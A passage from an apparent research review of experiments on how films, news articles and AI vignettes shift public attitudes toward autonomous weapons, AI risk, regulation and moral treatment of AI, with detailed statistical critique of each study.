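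The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Supporters of a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films. Young and Carpenter describe their experiment in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. A randomly chosen half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots".

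The label made no significant difference. Similarly, an earlier test by Carpenter found that support didn't depend on whether the question said "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or used neutral words. Asking people about the films first also had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the heaviest viewers of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first.

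In Horstmann and Krämer's survey, everyone rated fictional robots before saying whether robots would try to free themselves, so the ratings may have influenced the later answers. Young and Carpenter randomised the order and found that questions about fictional robots can shift later answers, but apparently only among people who have seen many robot films. That fits an emphasis frame, but people choose how many of these films they watch, so some other trait may explain why frequent viewers react more strongly.

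Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans oppose autonomous weapons for reasons other than films. In written comments, only a few respondents mentioned science fiction, and the rest gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections. A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, is consistent with that conclusion. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways across countries, while the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. But being reminded of a film is a much weaker treatment than watching one, so Young and Carpenter's null result doesn't rule out an effect of the films themselves.

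### Answers before and after

Other studies use the before-and-after questioning described earlier. Boch and five co-authors ran two experiments, reported in *From Pixels to Principles* (Boch, 2025), in which participants played chapters of *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game where people play as androids facing moral dilemmas. The first compared attitudes before and after play, and the second added a virtual-reality encounter with an AI agent. Players felt closer to AI, saw it more favourably as a possible companion and were more willing to hold AI systems morally responsible. Moral responsibility is different from moral consideration, because a person can blame a machine for what it does and still think that nothing done to it matters.

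The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, tested news articles and videos about the danger of AI in ten surveys of 50 people each. The American and Dutch participants, recruited through Prolific, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and then gave a new estimate. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

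Without a control group, that rise is weak evidence that the items persuaded anyone. Participants saw material arguing that the number should be high and faced the same question again minutes later, which makes a demand effect likely. Other participants may never have thought about the question and might have answered differently the second time whatever they watched. If a control group that watched something unrelated had moved from 13.5% to 16.5%, the effect of the items would be 3.8 points rather than 6.8.

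The average also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. If 68 of the 500 participants had each raised their estimate by 50 points and nobody else had changed theirs, the average would have risen by the same 6.8 points.

The Observatory's other measure is also flawed. Participants ranked the events most likely to end humanity, and the Observatory counted an item as effective for everyone who placed AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. This averaged 40% of participants, ranging from 26% to 64% across items. The Observatory did not subtract people who placed AI lower. If people were unsure of their rankings, a quarter might move AI up and a quarter might move it down by chance. The Observatory would then report that an item with no effect had raised awareness in 25% of participants.

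Comparing items with each other is more informative, because everyone answered the same questions twice and any demand effect should be similar across items. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, a significant difference. If the ten groups of participants were otherwise alike, the videos probably had some effect. It is less clear that the medium itself was responsible, because the items also differed in speaker, argument and length. One reader of the results suspected that length mattered.

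The Observatory also reports wide support for government regulation among participants whose awareness had risen, but they may have supported it before they saw anything. The Observatory did not test whether the higher estimates lasted, but suggests, based on earlier research, that about half of such an effect usually lasts.

### The missing experiment on AI rights

There appears to be no experiment, including from 2025 and 2026, that showed people a film or series, measured their support for both AI rights and restrictions on AI, and included a control group that saw nothing about AI. Brandt's study comes closest. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) measured opinion on developing, funding and banning AI, but used written messages and still images. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode and colleagues, 2024) notes that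 researchers know little about whether stories about AI influence public opinion.

Researchers have run such experiments on other subjects. According to Frontline, a 2024 study found that people who watched a docudrama about a wrongly convicted man on death row felt more empathy for prisoners and gave more support to reforming the US criminal justice system. Research on AI rights also needs to measure both sympathy for a group and support for a policy. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. Because fiction can evidently change one political attitude without changing a related one, a film experiment on AI should measure support for rights and support for restrictions separately.

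An experiment to fill the gap would need at least four groups. One would watch a film with a sympathetic android, another a film with a hostile AI, a third a documentary, and a control group a film of similar length without AI. The documentary could be *The AI Doc*, in which, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026), a father-to-be tries to come to terms with AI's dangers and promise. Each kind of portrayal would need several films, because any two films differ in cast, plot and mood as well as in how they treat AI. Detecting a small effect would take about 400 people per group, or 1,600 participants and, at two hours each, 3,200 hours of viewing, which may explain why nobody has done it.

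Researchers could borrow the questions on moral treatment and on bans from Pauketat and colleagues, as long as they analyse the item on banning sentient AI separately from those on altering human beings. They should also ask supporters of a ban for their reasons. Questions about the character on screen should be separate from questions about AI in general, because Brandt's students responded so differently to the two. Asking the general questions a few weeks before the film, mixed in with unrelated ones, would let researchers measure each person's change without making the purpose obvious. They could repeat the questions straight after the film and again some months later.

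Finally, the researchers could test transportation by varying how absorbed viewers become. Half of each group would watch normally, and the other half would note every continuity error, which should keep them from getting lost in the story. If absorption is what persuades people, the film should change the error-spotters' views much less than those of the other viewers.

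## Experiments that give people a news article

People can read a news article in two minutes, so researchers can test one on thousands of people. Most of the film and video experiments had between 50 and 200 participants. How well the results apply to ordinary life depends partly on how closely the test articles resemble the news that people see.

### Benefit and risk in ordinary coverage

Early coverage leaned towards the industry's view. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites 2018 research in which nearly 60% of UK articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, classified 208 articles published in three US newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. Benefits dominated 46% of the articles and costs 37%. Among articles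 that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

The trend in coverage since ChatGPT depends on what researchers count. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to judge the tone of English-language articles from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, against 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But the same North American outlets were negative in 41% of comparison articles, which mentioned AI only in passing or matched the search by accident, so they covered AI less negatively than other subjects. Headlines were negative less often than articles. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3% were positive and 5.1% negative.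 These figures needn't conflict, because a worrying article can have a neutral headline. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined news with press releases and social media, and found that coverage of chatbots in health care became more positive between late 2022 and late 2024.

Outlets also differ in which risks they emphasize. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that social, economic and environmental risks dominated coverage in six countries. In the United States, left-leaning outlets put those risks first, while right-leaning outlets put misuse by malicious actors first. The outlets Americans follow therefore affect which dangers come to mind, as well as how many. Hardly any of these are dangers to the AI itself, and none of the main categories of cost in the analysis by Vicsek and colleagues is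 about harm to an AI system.

### A benefit article and a risk article

The largest effects of a news article on opinion about AI come from an experiment by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), reported in *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*. In May 2024 they surveyed 3,165 US adults from a commercial panel matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 went straight to the questions, while 829 people first read a 426-word mock news article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All" and 877 first read a 405-word article about AI's risks.

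The two articles covered the same topics with opposite slants. On education, for example, the benefit group read that AI would tailor lessons to each pupil, while the risk group read that pupils might never learn to write properly and might spend more time with devices than with teachers.

Participants then rated how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). Compared with the control group, the benefit article raised the average of the five ratings by 0.40 points, and the risk article lowered it by 0.80. Support for developing AI further, also on a 7-point scale, rose by 0.24 after the benefit article and fell by 0.67 after the risk article. Palm and colleagues report the same rise and fall, with the same p-values, for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. This looks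 like a copying error in one of the two results, though it could be a coincidence.

The effect on support for restrictions was much smaller. Palm and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how important it is for the federal government to regulate AI's development. The risk article raised the average by 0.21 points (p = 0.008). The benefit article made no significant difference, although they had predicted it would lower support for regulation. The p-value and group sizes imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the risk article's effect was about d = 0.12, which would turn an even split into roughly 55/45.

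People who read the risk article also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications. Most people who agree with this probably just mean that developers should be careful. Taken literally, it is a stricter demand than regulation, since nobody can foresee every problem.

Palm and colleagues also report that the risk article reduced trust in science by 0.22 points, but they measured this by asking whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Someone who trusts scientists can still think that inventions have side effects, so the question is a better measure of optimism about science than of trust. The benefit article changed neither this answer nor the one about caution.

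The five ratings of AI's impact may overstate how much people changed their minds, because they cover the same topics as the articles. For example, people who have just read that AI will damage education are then asked whether it will. The regulation question is a better test of persuasion because people have to draw their own conclusion, and the effect on it was about a quarter as large in points.

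### Why the control group matters

Palm and colleagues ended the survey for anyone in the two article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The rule is reasonable because nobody can properly read 400 words that fast, but it removed nobody from the control group, which had no article to read. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to all three groups, the final counts mean that more than a third of those assigned to each article dropped out. The control group would then still include the kind of people the rule removed from the article groups.

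This could change the apparent difference between the two articles' effects. Suppose that people who skim rate AI's impact 0.55 points higher than careful readers do and make up 36% of the control group. They would raise the control average by about 0.2 points. Compared with only the careful readers in the control group, the benefit article's effect would be +0.60 instead of +0.40, and the risk article's would be −0.60 instead of −0.80, so the two articles would be equally persuasive.

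We don't know whether skimmers like AI more, less or about the same. The 1.20-point gap between the two article groups is more reliable, because the same rule applied to both.

### One sentence instead of an article

Bingaman and colleagues tested the same idea four years earlier with single sentences. They gave the 1,936 adults in Brewer and colleagues' March 2020 survey a definition of AI, followed by a sentence about progress, a sentence about danger, both sentences or neither. People in the progress group read that some say AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". People in the danger group read that it could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity". The researchers measured support with the same 0-to-4 score, which averages three questions, including one on banning AI.

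The control group averaged 2.50, the group that read only the progress sentence 2.59, and the group that read only the danger sentence 2.41. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, but they differed significantly from each other (d = 0.17). People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to the control group. This is consistent with opposing frames cancelling out, but the effects of the single sentences were too small to test that well.

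Some participants also saw pictures, either of Siri and Alexa, of real household robots, or of Skynet, the Terminator and Ultron. The pictures alone made no difference, much as mentioning killer robots made none in Young and Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons. But the pictures did affect support when combined with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the sentence about progress, and lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the sentence about danger.

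That half-point gap is probably an overestimate, since it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each. Even if what participants saw had no effect, the top group would typically score about 0.3 points above the bottom one by chance.

Bingaman and colleagues attribute their small effects to the brief, single exposure. Palm and colleagues agree, and add that their own articles combined many arguments. Their risk article had an effect of roughly d = 0.4 on support for developing AI, about four times that of the sentence about danger. Other differences between the studies may have contributed to this gap. By 2024 many more people had used a chatbot or read about one, so a warning about jobs may have seemed more credible than in 2020. Palm and colleagues also removed people who didn't read the article, while Bingaman and colleagues could hardly check whether people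 had taken in one sentence. Bingaman and colleagues also suspect, based on research on nanotechnology, that vague claims about humanity may persuade less than claims about a reader's own doctor or child's school.

### AI and the environment

Reading about AI's potential to save energy may have reduced support for regulation in an experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a discussion paper from the IZA institute in Bonn. They surveyed 2,142 Americans on Prolific. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if the country also adopted efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland does. Half of each group read that the information came from a scientist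 and half that it came from the news. A control group read nothing.

The control group's average view of AI's effect on the environment was 8.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. The positive texts raised it by 20.5 points and the negative texts lowered it by 29.4. When asked what impact AI had "according to the text", participants gave average scores above 70 for the positive texts and below −70 for the negative ones. Their own beliefs averaged about 29 and −21, so they weren't just repeating what they had read.

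The evidence that positive messages lower support for regulation is weak, although the paper's abstract lists this as one of their effects. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies fell by 4.2 points after the positive texts (p = 0.069) and rose by 5.4 points after the negative ones (p = 0.027). Among the positive texts, only the one attributed to the news reduced support significantly, by 6.0 points.

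These p-values also come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Brodeur and colleagues had preregistered that direction, which justifies using one-sided tests. With the two-sided tests that Palm and colleagues used, the p-values would be about 0.14 and 0.054, so neither result would be significant.

The two experiments therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. If the five groups in the environmental experiment were about equal in size, the negative texts raised support for regulation by about 0.11 standard deviations, almost the same as the effect of Palm and colleagues' risk article, and the positive texts lowered it by about 0.09. A decrease of 0.09 standard deviations would be about 0.16 points on Palm and colleagues' scale, and their experiment would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting it. A benefit article may well reduce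 support for regulation slightly, but neither experiment was large enough to show it.

The positive text told participants that the biggest savings need policy as well as technology. This gave them a reason to want the government involved, which may also have weakened the text's effect.

On nearly every question, including those on policy, people responded about the same way whether the information came from a scientist or a news outlet.

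### Do warnings persuade more than promises?

Palm and colleagues' results suggest that bad news about AI is at least about twice as persuasive as good news. The other two experiments only partly support this.

| Outcome (scale) | Benefit message | Risk message |
|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues: AI's impact on daily life (1–7) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Palm and colleagues: support for developing AI (1–7) | +0.24 | −0.67 |
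| Palm and colleagues: importance of federal regulation (1–7) | not significant | +0.21 |
| Bingaman and colleagues: support for AI (0–4) | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Brodeur and colleagues: AI's impact on the environment (−100 to 100) | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: stricter environmental rules for AI companies (−100 to 100) | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
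| Brodeur and colleagues: subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling (−100 to 100) | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The one-sentence frames moved people equally in both directions. In the environmental experiment, the negative texts changed beliefs more, but the positive texts changed support for subsidies more. Brodeur and colleagues suggest the positive texts had more effect on support for subsidies because both were about buildings.

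People who read the negative texts were also 10.5 points more negative about what AI will do to humanity, while the positive texts had no such effect. Bad news may change people's wider views of AI more easily than good news does. The difference may also come from the wording, because the negative texts were about AI in general, including ChatGPT, and the positive ones were about a specialised use.

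An experiment with one article on each side can't show whether people respond more to bad news in general or whether the article against AI was more convincing. A writer can make a weak case for AI and a strong case against it without intending to, even if the word counts match. Researchers would need several articles on each side and would have to ask other people beforehand how convincing each one is, so that they could compare promises and warnings of equal strength.

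Another possible explanation is that people already know about AI's benefits. If most coverage has presented AI as useful, a benefit article repeats familiar points, while a risk article adds new ones. In that case, the gap between the two articles' effects should shrink or reverse among people whose usual news is already full of warnings. Researchers could test this just by asking participants which outlets they follow.

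### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants on Prolific. They ran all three in 2024, two in the United States and one in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

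Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about catastrophic risks, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style couldn't explain the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how serious they would be.

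The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, but the 0.12 increase was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

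The only sign that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale (p = 0.051 after correction). In the third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher than in the control group, which was not significant. The two results average to a fall of about 0.15 points, which would hardly matter even if it were real. Whichever headlines they read, people also worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, in terms of both AI's capability and the likelihood of harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested campaign messages, similarly report that public concern rises when the message is about nearby harms such as job losses.

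This is good evidence against the claim that readers of alarming headlines stop caring about anything else. But a questionnaire can't test the critics' other claim, that warnings of extinction draw institutions' attention away from present harms. Participants rated each danger separately and could give them all a 9, while a parliament with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether warnings of extinction affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to immediate problems has not declined as talk of extinction has grown, and in some cases has risen. That counts against the institutional claim, though attention to present harms might have risen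 faster without the talk of extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article focuses on perceptions of risk. Palm and colleagues found a gap between people's beliefs about AI and their support for regulating it, which shows that someone can think AI is more dangerous without wanting a law about it.

### Telling people that scientists agree

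Other messages leave out most of the arguments and report what experts think. They are based on the gateway belief model, which researchers developed mainly to explain opinion on climate change. In this model, people who learn that nearly all scientists agree on something first revise their estimate of how many scientists agree. That makes them more likely to believe it themselves, which in turn makes them more willing to support action.

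*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments that applied the model to beneficial uses of AI. The messages raised the perceived level of agreement among scientists, and people who perceived more agreement held more favourable beliefs about such AI and felt more hopeful. Both were associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it. The route through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists work well together, while the route through hope was stronger among those confident that they do.

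These are indirect effects, and they have the same weakness as the one Appel and colleagues calculated for *Robot and Frank*. Hopeful people may have supported AI research whatever they read.

The experiments also don't bear directly on restrictions. People can support research into useful AI and still want strict rules for it, just as people who favour medical research usually want drugs tested. A message that scientists agree AI needs regulation might work through the same steps, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

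The same method could be used for AI rights with a true message, such as one citing the agreement that Harris and Anthis found among scholars. However, people who write about the moral status of machines are a self-selected group, and "most authors on this subject agree" is a much weaker claim than "most scientists agree". An accurately worded message might therefore have little effect.

### From the experiment to ordinary reading

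All these experiments measure how people react to articles that researchers gave them. Outside a survey, most people never open a given article. If one adult in ten read Palm and colleagues' risk article and reacted as their participants did, average support for regulation across the population would rise by about 0.02 points instead of 0.21. Readers also choose articles that suit them, so a warning about AI may mostly reach people who are already worried.

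These experiments may understate the effect of repeated coverage. A reader who sees a story about AI and job losses every week for a year sees far more coverage than anyone in these experiments. Nobody has shown whether fifty articles have fifty times the effect of one, or whether most of the effect comes from the first few.

Real articles are also less one-sided than the mock ones. In the sample analysed by Vicsek and colleagues, 15% of articles mentioned only costs and 18% only benefits, so about two-thirds were not one-sided. Experiments with one-sided articles therefore probably overstate how much a typical report changes opinion. Palm and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing articles that compete with each other. They also can't tell which of their arguments worked, because each article combined jobs, health, safety and education. A reader of the risk article may have responded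 only to the passage on surveillance.

Participants answered within minutes of reading, and the effect of an emphasis frame should fade as other things come to mind. None of the three experiments in the table followed people up, and a shift that disappears within days would matter little to a legislator. A title such as "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All" also invites demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. What participants said they believed differed from what they said the environmental texts claimed, which suggests that few simply went along with the message, though some may have moved their answers partway toward it.

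The main limit of these experiments as evidence on AI rights is that the researchers didn't ask about them. Palm and colleagues asked about federal regulation, Brodeur and colleagues about environmental rules, and Bingaman and colleagues about a total ban, which they averaged with two other items, so the result for the ban alone can't be seen. All three questions are about limiting AI to protect people or the environment. The answers don't show whether readers who become more worried about AI also care less about how people treat it.

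According to Palm and colleagues' summary, their risk article included the harm that "unfeeling robots" could do. That phrase implies that robots can't feel, so the article could have lowered moral consideration for AI while raising support for regulation. If only the emphasis on risk mattered, the article should not change answers to an item such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect." Adding that item to the next experiment would take each participant about ten seconds.

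## Experiments that describe an AI as sentient, independent or humanlike

The news experiments gave people arguments about AI as a whole. Other researchers describe one imaginary AI system in a vignette, change a single trait, and compare readers' attitudes. The versions can be nearly identical apart from that trait, which is hardly possible with two films. Pauketat and colleagues also asked the same readers about the moral treatment of AI and bans on it, which none of the film or news experiments did.

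### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues wanted to separate sentience from autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself), two traits that stories usually combine. Film androids that turn out to have feelings often also escape or rebel, so either trait could explain why such a film alarms viewers. Participants in a pilot study also mixed the two traits, linking free will to both.

Pauketat and colleagues recruited 2,702 Americans on Prolific for the four main experiments and preregistered their predictions. Participants read about Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Each description consisted of seven statements and a short story about a cool breeze.

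| Corion is described as | One of the statements | What happens when the breeze cools the room |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | "can turn themselves on at any time" | Corion turns itself on, abandons its calculations and reads about wind and heat |
| Not independent | "cannot turn themselves on ever" | Corion stays off until someone needs a calculation |
| Sentient | "has unlimited sensing capacities" | Corion feels intense pleasure and stays content for a long time |
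| Not sentient | "does not have moods or emotions" | Corion feels nothing |

All participants then read about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working. After rating Corion's capacities, participants answered questions about AI in general on 7-point scales. Six items covered moral treatment, three fairness ("I believe that considerations of fairness apply to robots/AIs too"), three harm ("Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people") and three bans.

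The overtime story may have influenced the results by making all participants think about fairness, since even those given the unfeeling version of Corion read that its boss treated it badly. A story in which Corion simply did its job might have produced larger or smaller differences between the groups.

### Experiments 1 and 2: one trait at a time

In Experiment 1, 254 people read that Corion either was or was not independent. The first group rated its independence 75 out of 100 on average, and the second group rated it 12. The first group also rated Corion about 30 points more sentient, although the description didn't mention feelings.

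Describing an AI as independent increased both sympathy and fear. Support for treating AI morally rose by about 0.6 points (d = 0.44), concern for fairness by 0.5 (d = 0.33) and perceived harm by 0.5 (d = 0.28). Support for bans rose by 0.24 points (d = 0.12), which was not statistically significant. With about 127 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.35 or more, so it doesn't rule out a small effect on bans.

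In Experiment 2, 256 other people read either that Corion was sentient or that it was not, and on average rated its sentience at 69 and 6, respectively. The sentient description raised concern for fairness by 0.40 points (d = 0.26), perceived harm by 0.53 (d = 0.32) and support for bans by 0.60 (d = 0.30). An effect of d = 0.30 would turn an even split on bans into about 62% for and 38% against. Moral treatment also rose by 0.34 points, but this narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

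This is the clearest evidence that a single portrayal can increase both concern for AI and support for restricting it, but it is not very strong. The p-values for fairness, harm and bans were 0.036, 0.011 and 0.016. A Bonferroni correction for the four attitudes lowers the threshold to 0.0125, and only the effect on harm passes.

The averages also don't show whether the same people changed both attitudes. Some readers may have felt sorry for Corion while others became frightened of it. This matters to campaigners because a film that changes both attitudes in the same people could create supporters who want sentient AI both protected and banned, while a film that changes each attitude in different people would divide its audience.

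The description's wording may also have caused some of the alarm. Readers could have seen an office assistant with "unlimited sensing capacities" as a surveillance device, a concern that has little to do with whether it can feel pleasure.

### Experiments 3 and 4: both traits together

Experiment 3 divided 741 participants into four groups. One group read that Corion was both sentient and independent, one that it was neither, and the other two that it had one trait but not the other. Pauketat and colleagues could compare everyone who read the sentient description with everyone who read the opposite, and do the same for independence. Experiment 4 repeated this with 1,451 people, but without labeling the descriptions "autonomy" and "sentience".

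For these two experiments, the article gives F statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them. They convert to d by the formula d ≈ 2 × √(F / degrees of freedom). For example, the effect of sentience on fairness in Experiment 3 is 2 × √(12.49 / 737) ≈ 0.26. The table shows all the effects on attitudes, with "n.s." for those that were not significant.

| Attitude to AI | Sentient: Exp. 2 | Sentient: Exp. 3 | Sentient: Exp. 4 | Independent: Exp. 1 | Independent: Exp. 3 | Independent: Exp. 4 |
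|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral treatment | n.s. (0.24) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Fairness | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | n.s. (0.14) | 0.18 |
| Perceived harm | 0.32 | n.s. | n.s. | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Support for bans | 0.30 | −0.15 | n.s. | n.s. (0.12) | n.s. | n.s. |

Describing an AI as sentient had a similar effect on concern about fairness to it in all three experiments. Its effect on support for bans was positive in the first, negative in the second and almost zero in the third, averaging about −0.02 (±0.08) when weighted by number of participants. The best single estimate is that describing an AI as sentient makes people more concerned about fairness to it and doesn't change their support for bans. But chance alone would seldom make the three results on bans differ this much, so some difference between the experiments probably affected them.

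Describing an AI as independent, by contrast, increased perceived harm all three times but never significantly affected support for bans. This is surprising because people who saw more harm in AI were also much more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58 in the four experiments. These results therefore give no clear evidence that campaigners can win support for a ban by frightening people about AI's independence.

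In Experiment 4, people who read that Corion was neither sentient nor independent had the lowest scores for moral treatment and fairness. People who read that it had both traits did not score clearly higher than those who read that it had only one. Either trait alone seems to be enough to gain some sympathy. But the experiment had no neutral control group, so part of the effect may be that describing Corion as having neither trait lowered scores.

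### Why the effect on bans came and went

Pauketat and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal in Experiment 3. One is that ChatGPT's release before that experiment had changed the news about AI, so a machine with feelings may no longer have seemed so strange. None of the experiments tests this explanation.

The other explanation is that the labels confused people. Experiment 3 presented sentience and autonomy as separate traits, but participants may have thought of a sentient machine as one that also acts independently. Removing the labels in Experiment 4 eliminated the reversal but didn't restore the increase found in Experiment 2.

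Perceived independence may also help explain why sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2. In that experiment, describing the AI as sentient raised its perceived independence by about 37 points, and independence raised perceived harm every time it was tested. The descriptions in Experiments 3 and 4 stated whether Corion was independent, so readers had less to infer.

Perceived independence explains the effect on bans less well. In Experiment 1, a 63-point increase in perceived independence came with a 0.24-point increase in support for bans. At that rate, the 37-point increase in Experiment 2 should have raised support by about 0.14 points, but support rose by 0.60. Either sentience itself made those readers want a ban, or part of the result was due to chance.

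The result is harder to interpret because the ban index mixes different kinds of items. Its item on sentient AI matches the description so closely that it might have produced the whole effect. Pauketat and colleagues report consistent results without that item, but the remaining items are all about altering human beings, which has nothing to do with Corion. If reading about a contented office assistant makes people want to ban AI-enhanced humans, the description has probably made them uneasy about advanced technology in general. The result therefore doesn't show that they want to protect machines from suffering by never building them.

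Real media portrayals resemble Experiment 2 more than the later experiments, because a film about an android with feelings rarely makes clear that the android can't act independently. Such a film might therefore raise support for bans, even though sentience doesn't raise it when separated from independence.

### The meta-analysis

Pauketat and colleagues also averaged the effects from all four experiments in a meta-analysis. The average effect was larger for sentience (d = 0.90) than for independence (d = 0.70). Both are far larger than any effect on attitudes in the table, because the averages also include ratings of Corion's own mind. Participants who had just read that Corion has feelings naturally rated it higher on feelings, and such effects often exceeded d = 1. Leaving out the ratings of autonomy and sentience gave consistent results, but that analysis still included ratings of Corion's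 mind in general. Only six of the 42 effects in the meta-analysis concern bans, so it can't show whether describing an AI as sentient makes people want a ban.

In Experiment 2, the description raised perceived sentience by nearly three standard deviations but concern for fairness by about a quarter of one. Most readers who accepted that Corion could feel changed their views on fairness to AI only a little. Caviola (2025) notes in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that people might believe AIs are sentient and still think they deserve little or no protection, as many do with animals. But the fairness questions were about AI in general, and a reader could reasonably think that Corion's feelings are no evidence that other systems can feel.

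### Which traits matter most

A portrayal can give an AI many traits besides sentience and independence. Researchers can compare more of them with a conjoint experiment, a method from marketing. For example, a company could learn what buyers value in a phone by showing them pairs of imaginary phones with randomly varied prices, screens and batteries, and asking which they would buy. Because the computer sets each feature at random, phones with big batteries are on average no cheaper or better in other ways than phones with small ones. So if people choose the phones with big batteries more often, the battery must be the reason.

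In one such experiment, 1,163 Americans on Prolific read tables describing pairs of "artificial beings" and said which it would be more morally wrong to harm. The researchers varied 11 features but showed each participant only seven to keep the tables readable. Each person judged 13 pairs, for a total of 30,238 descriptions. Most features had three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent".

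The next table shows how much more often people chose a being with the highest level of a feature than one with the lowest.

| Feature | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Has a humanlike body (compared with no body) | 16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Communicates in human language | 11 |
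| Behaves autonomously | 11 |
| Exists for companionship (compared with working for a business) | 10 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |
| Uses intelligence ("to a great extent" compared with "somewhat") | 8 |

The figures imply that people chose about 39% of the beings that don't express emotions, 49% of those that express them somewhat, and 61% of those that express them to a great extent. All 11 features had a significant effect. Four of the five with the largest effects concern how well the being treats people or responds to their feelings. The other is a humanlike body, which had more than twice the effect of a robot-like one (16 points against 7).

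The researchers think people see AIs as threatening and give them the most moral consideration only if they seem to mean well. If so, a kind machine that can feel could win sympathy without increasing support for bans, while Corion, whose description doesn't mention its attitude to people, might increase both sympathy and support for bans. But the researchers didn't ask participants about threat or bans, and a simpler explanation is that many people think it worse to hurt someone good than someone cruel. They may apply the same rule to machines without feeling threatened by them.

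The results also don't measure how much people care about any of these beings. Participants had to choose one from each pair, even if they thought harming any machine was fine. The percentages rank the features by importance, and we can't compare them with the changes on Corion's 7-point scales.

The descriptions mentioned only behaviour, such as expressing emotions, and didn't say that any being has feelings, because some people think a machine can't feel anything. A being that expresses emotions is closer to what people see in a film or a chatbot than one that definitely has them.

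### A colleague called Emma

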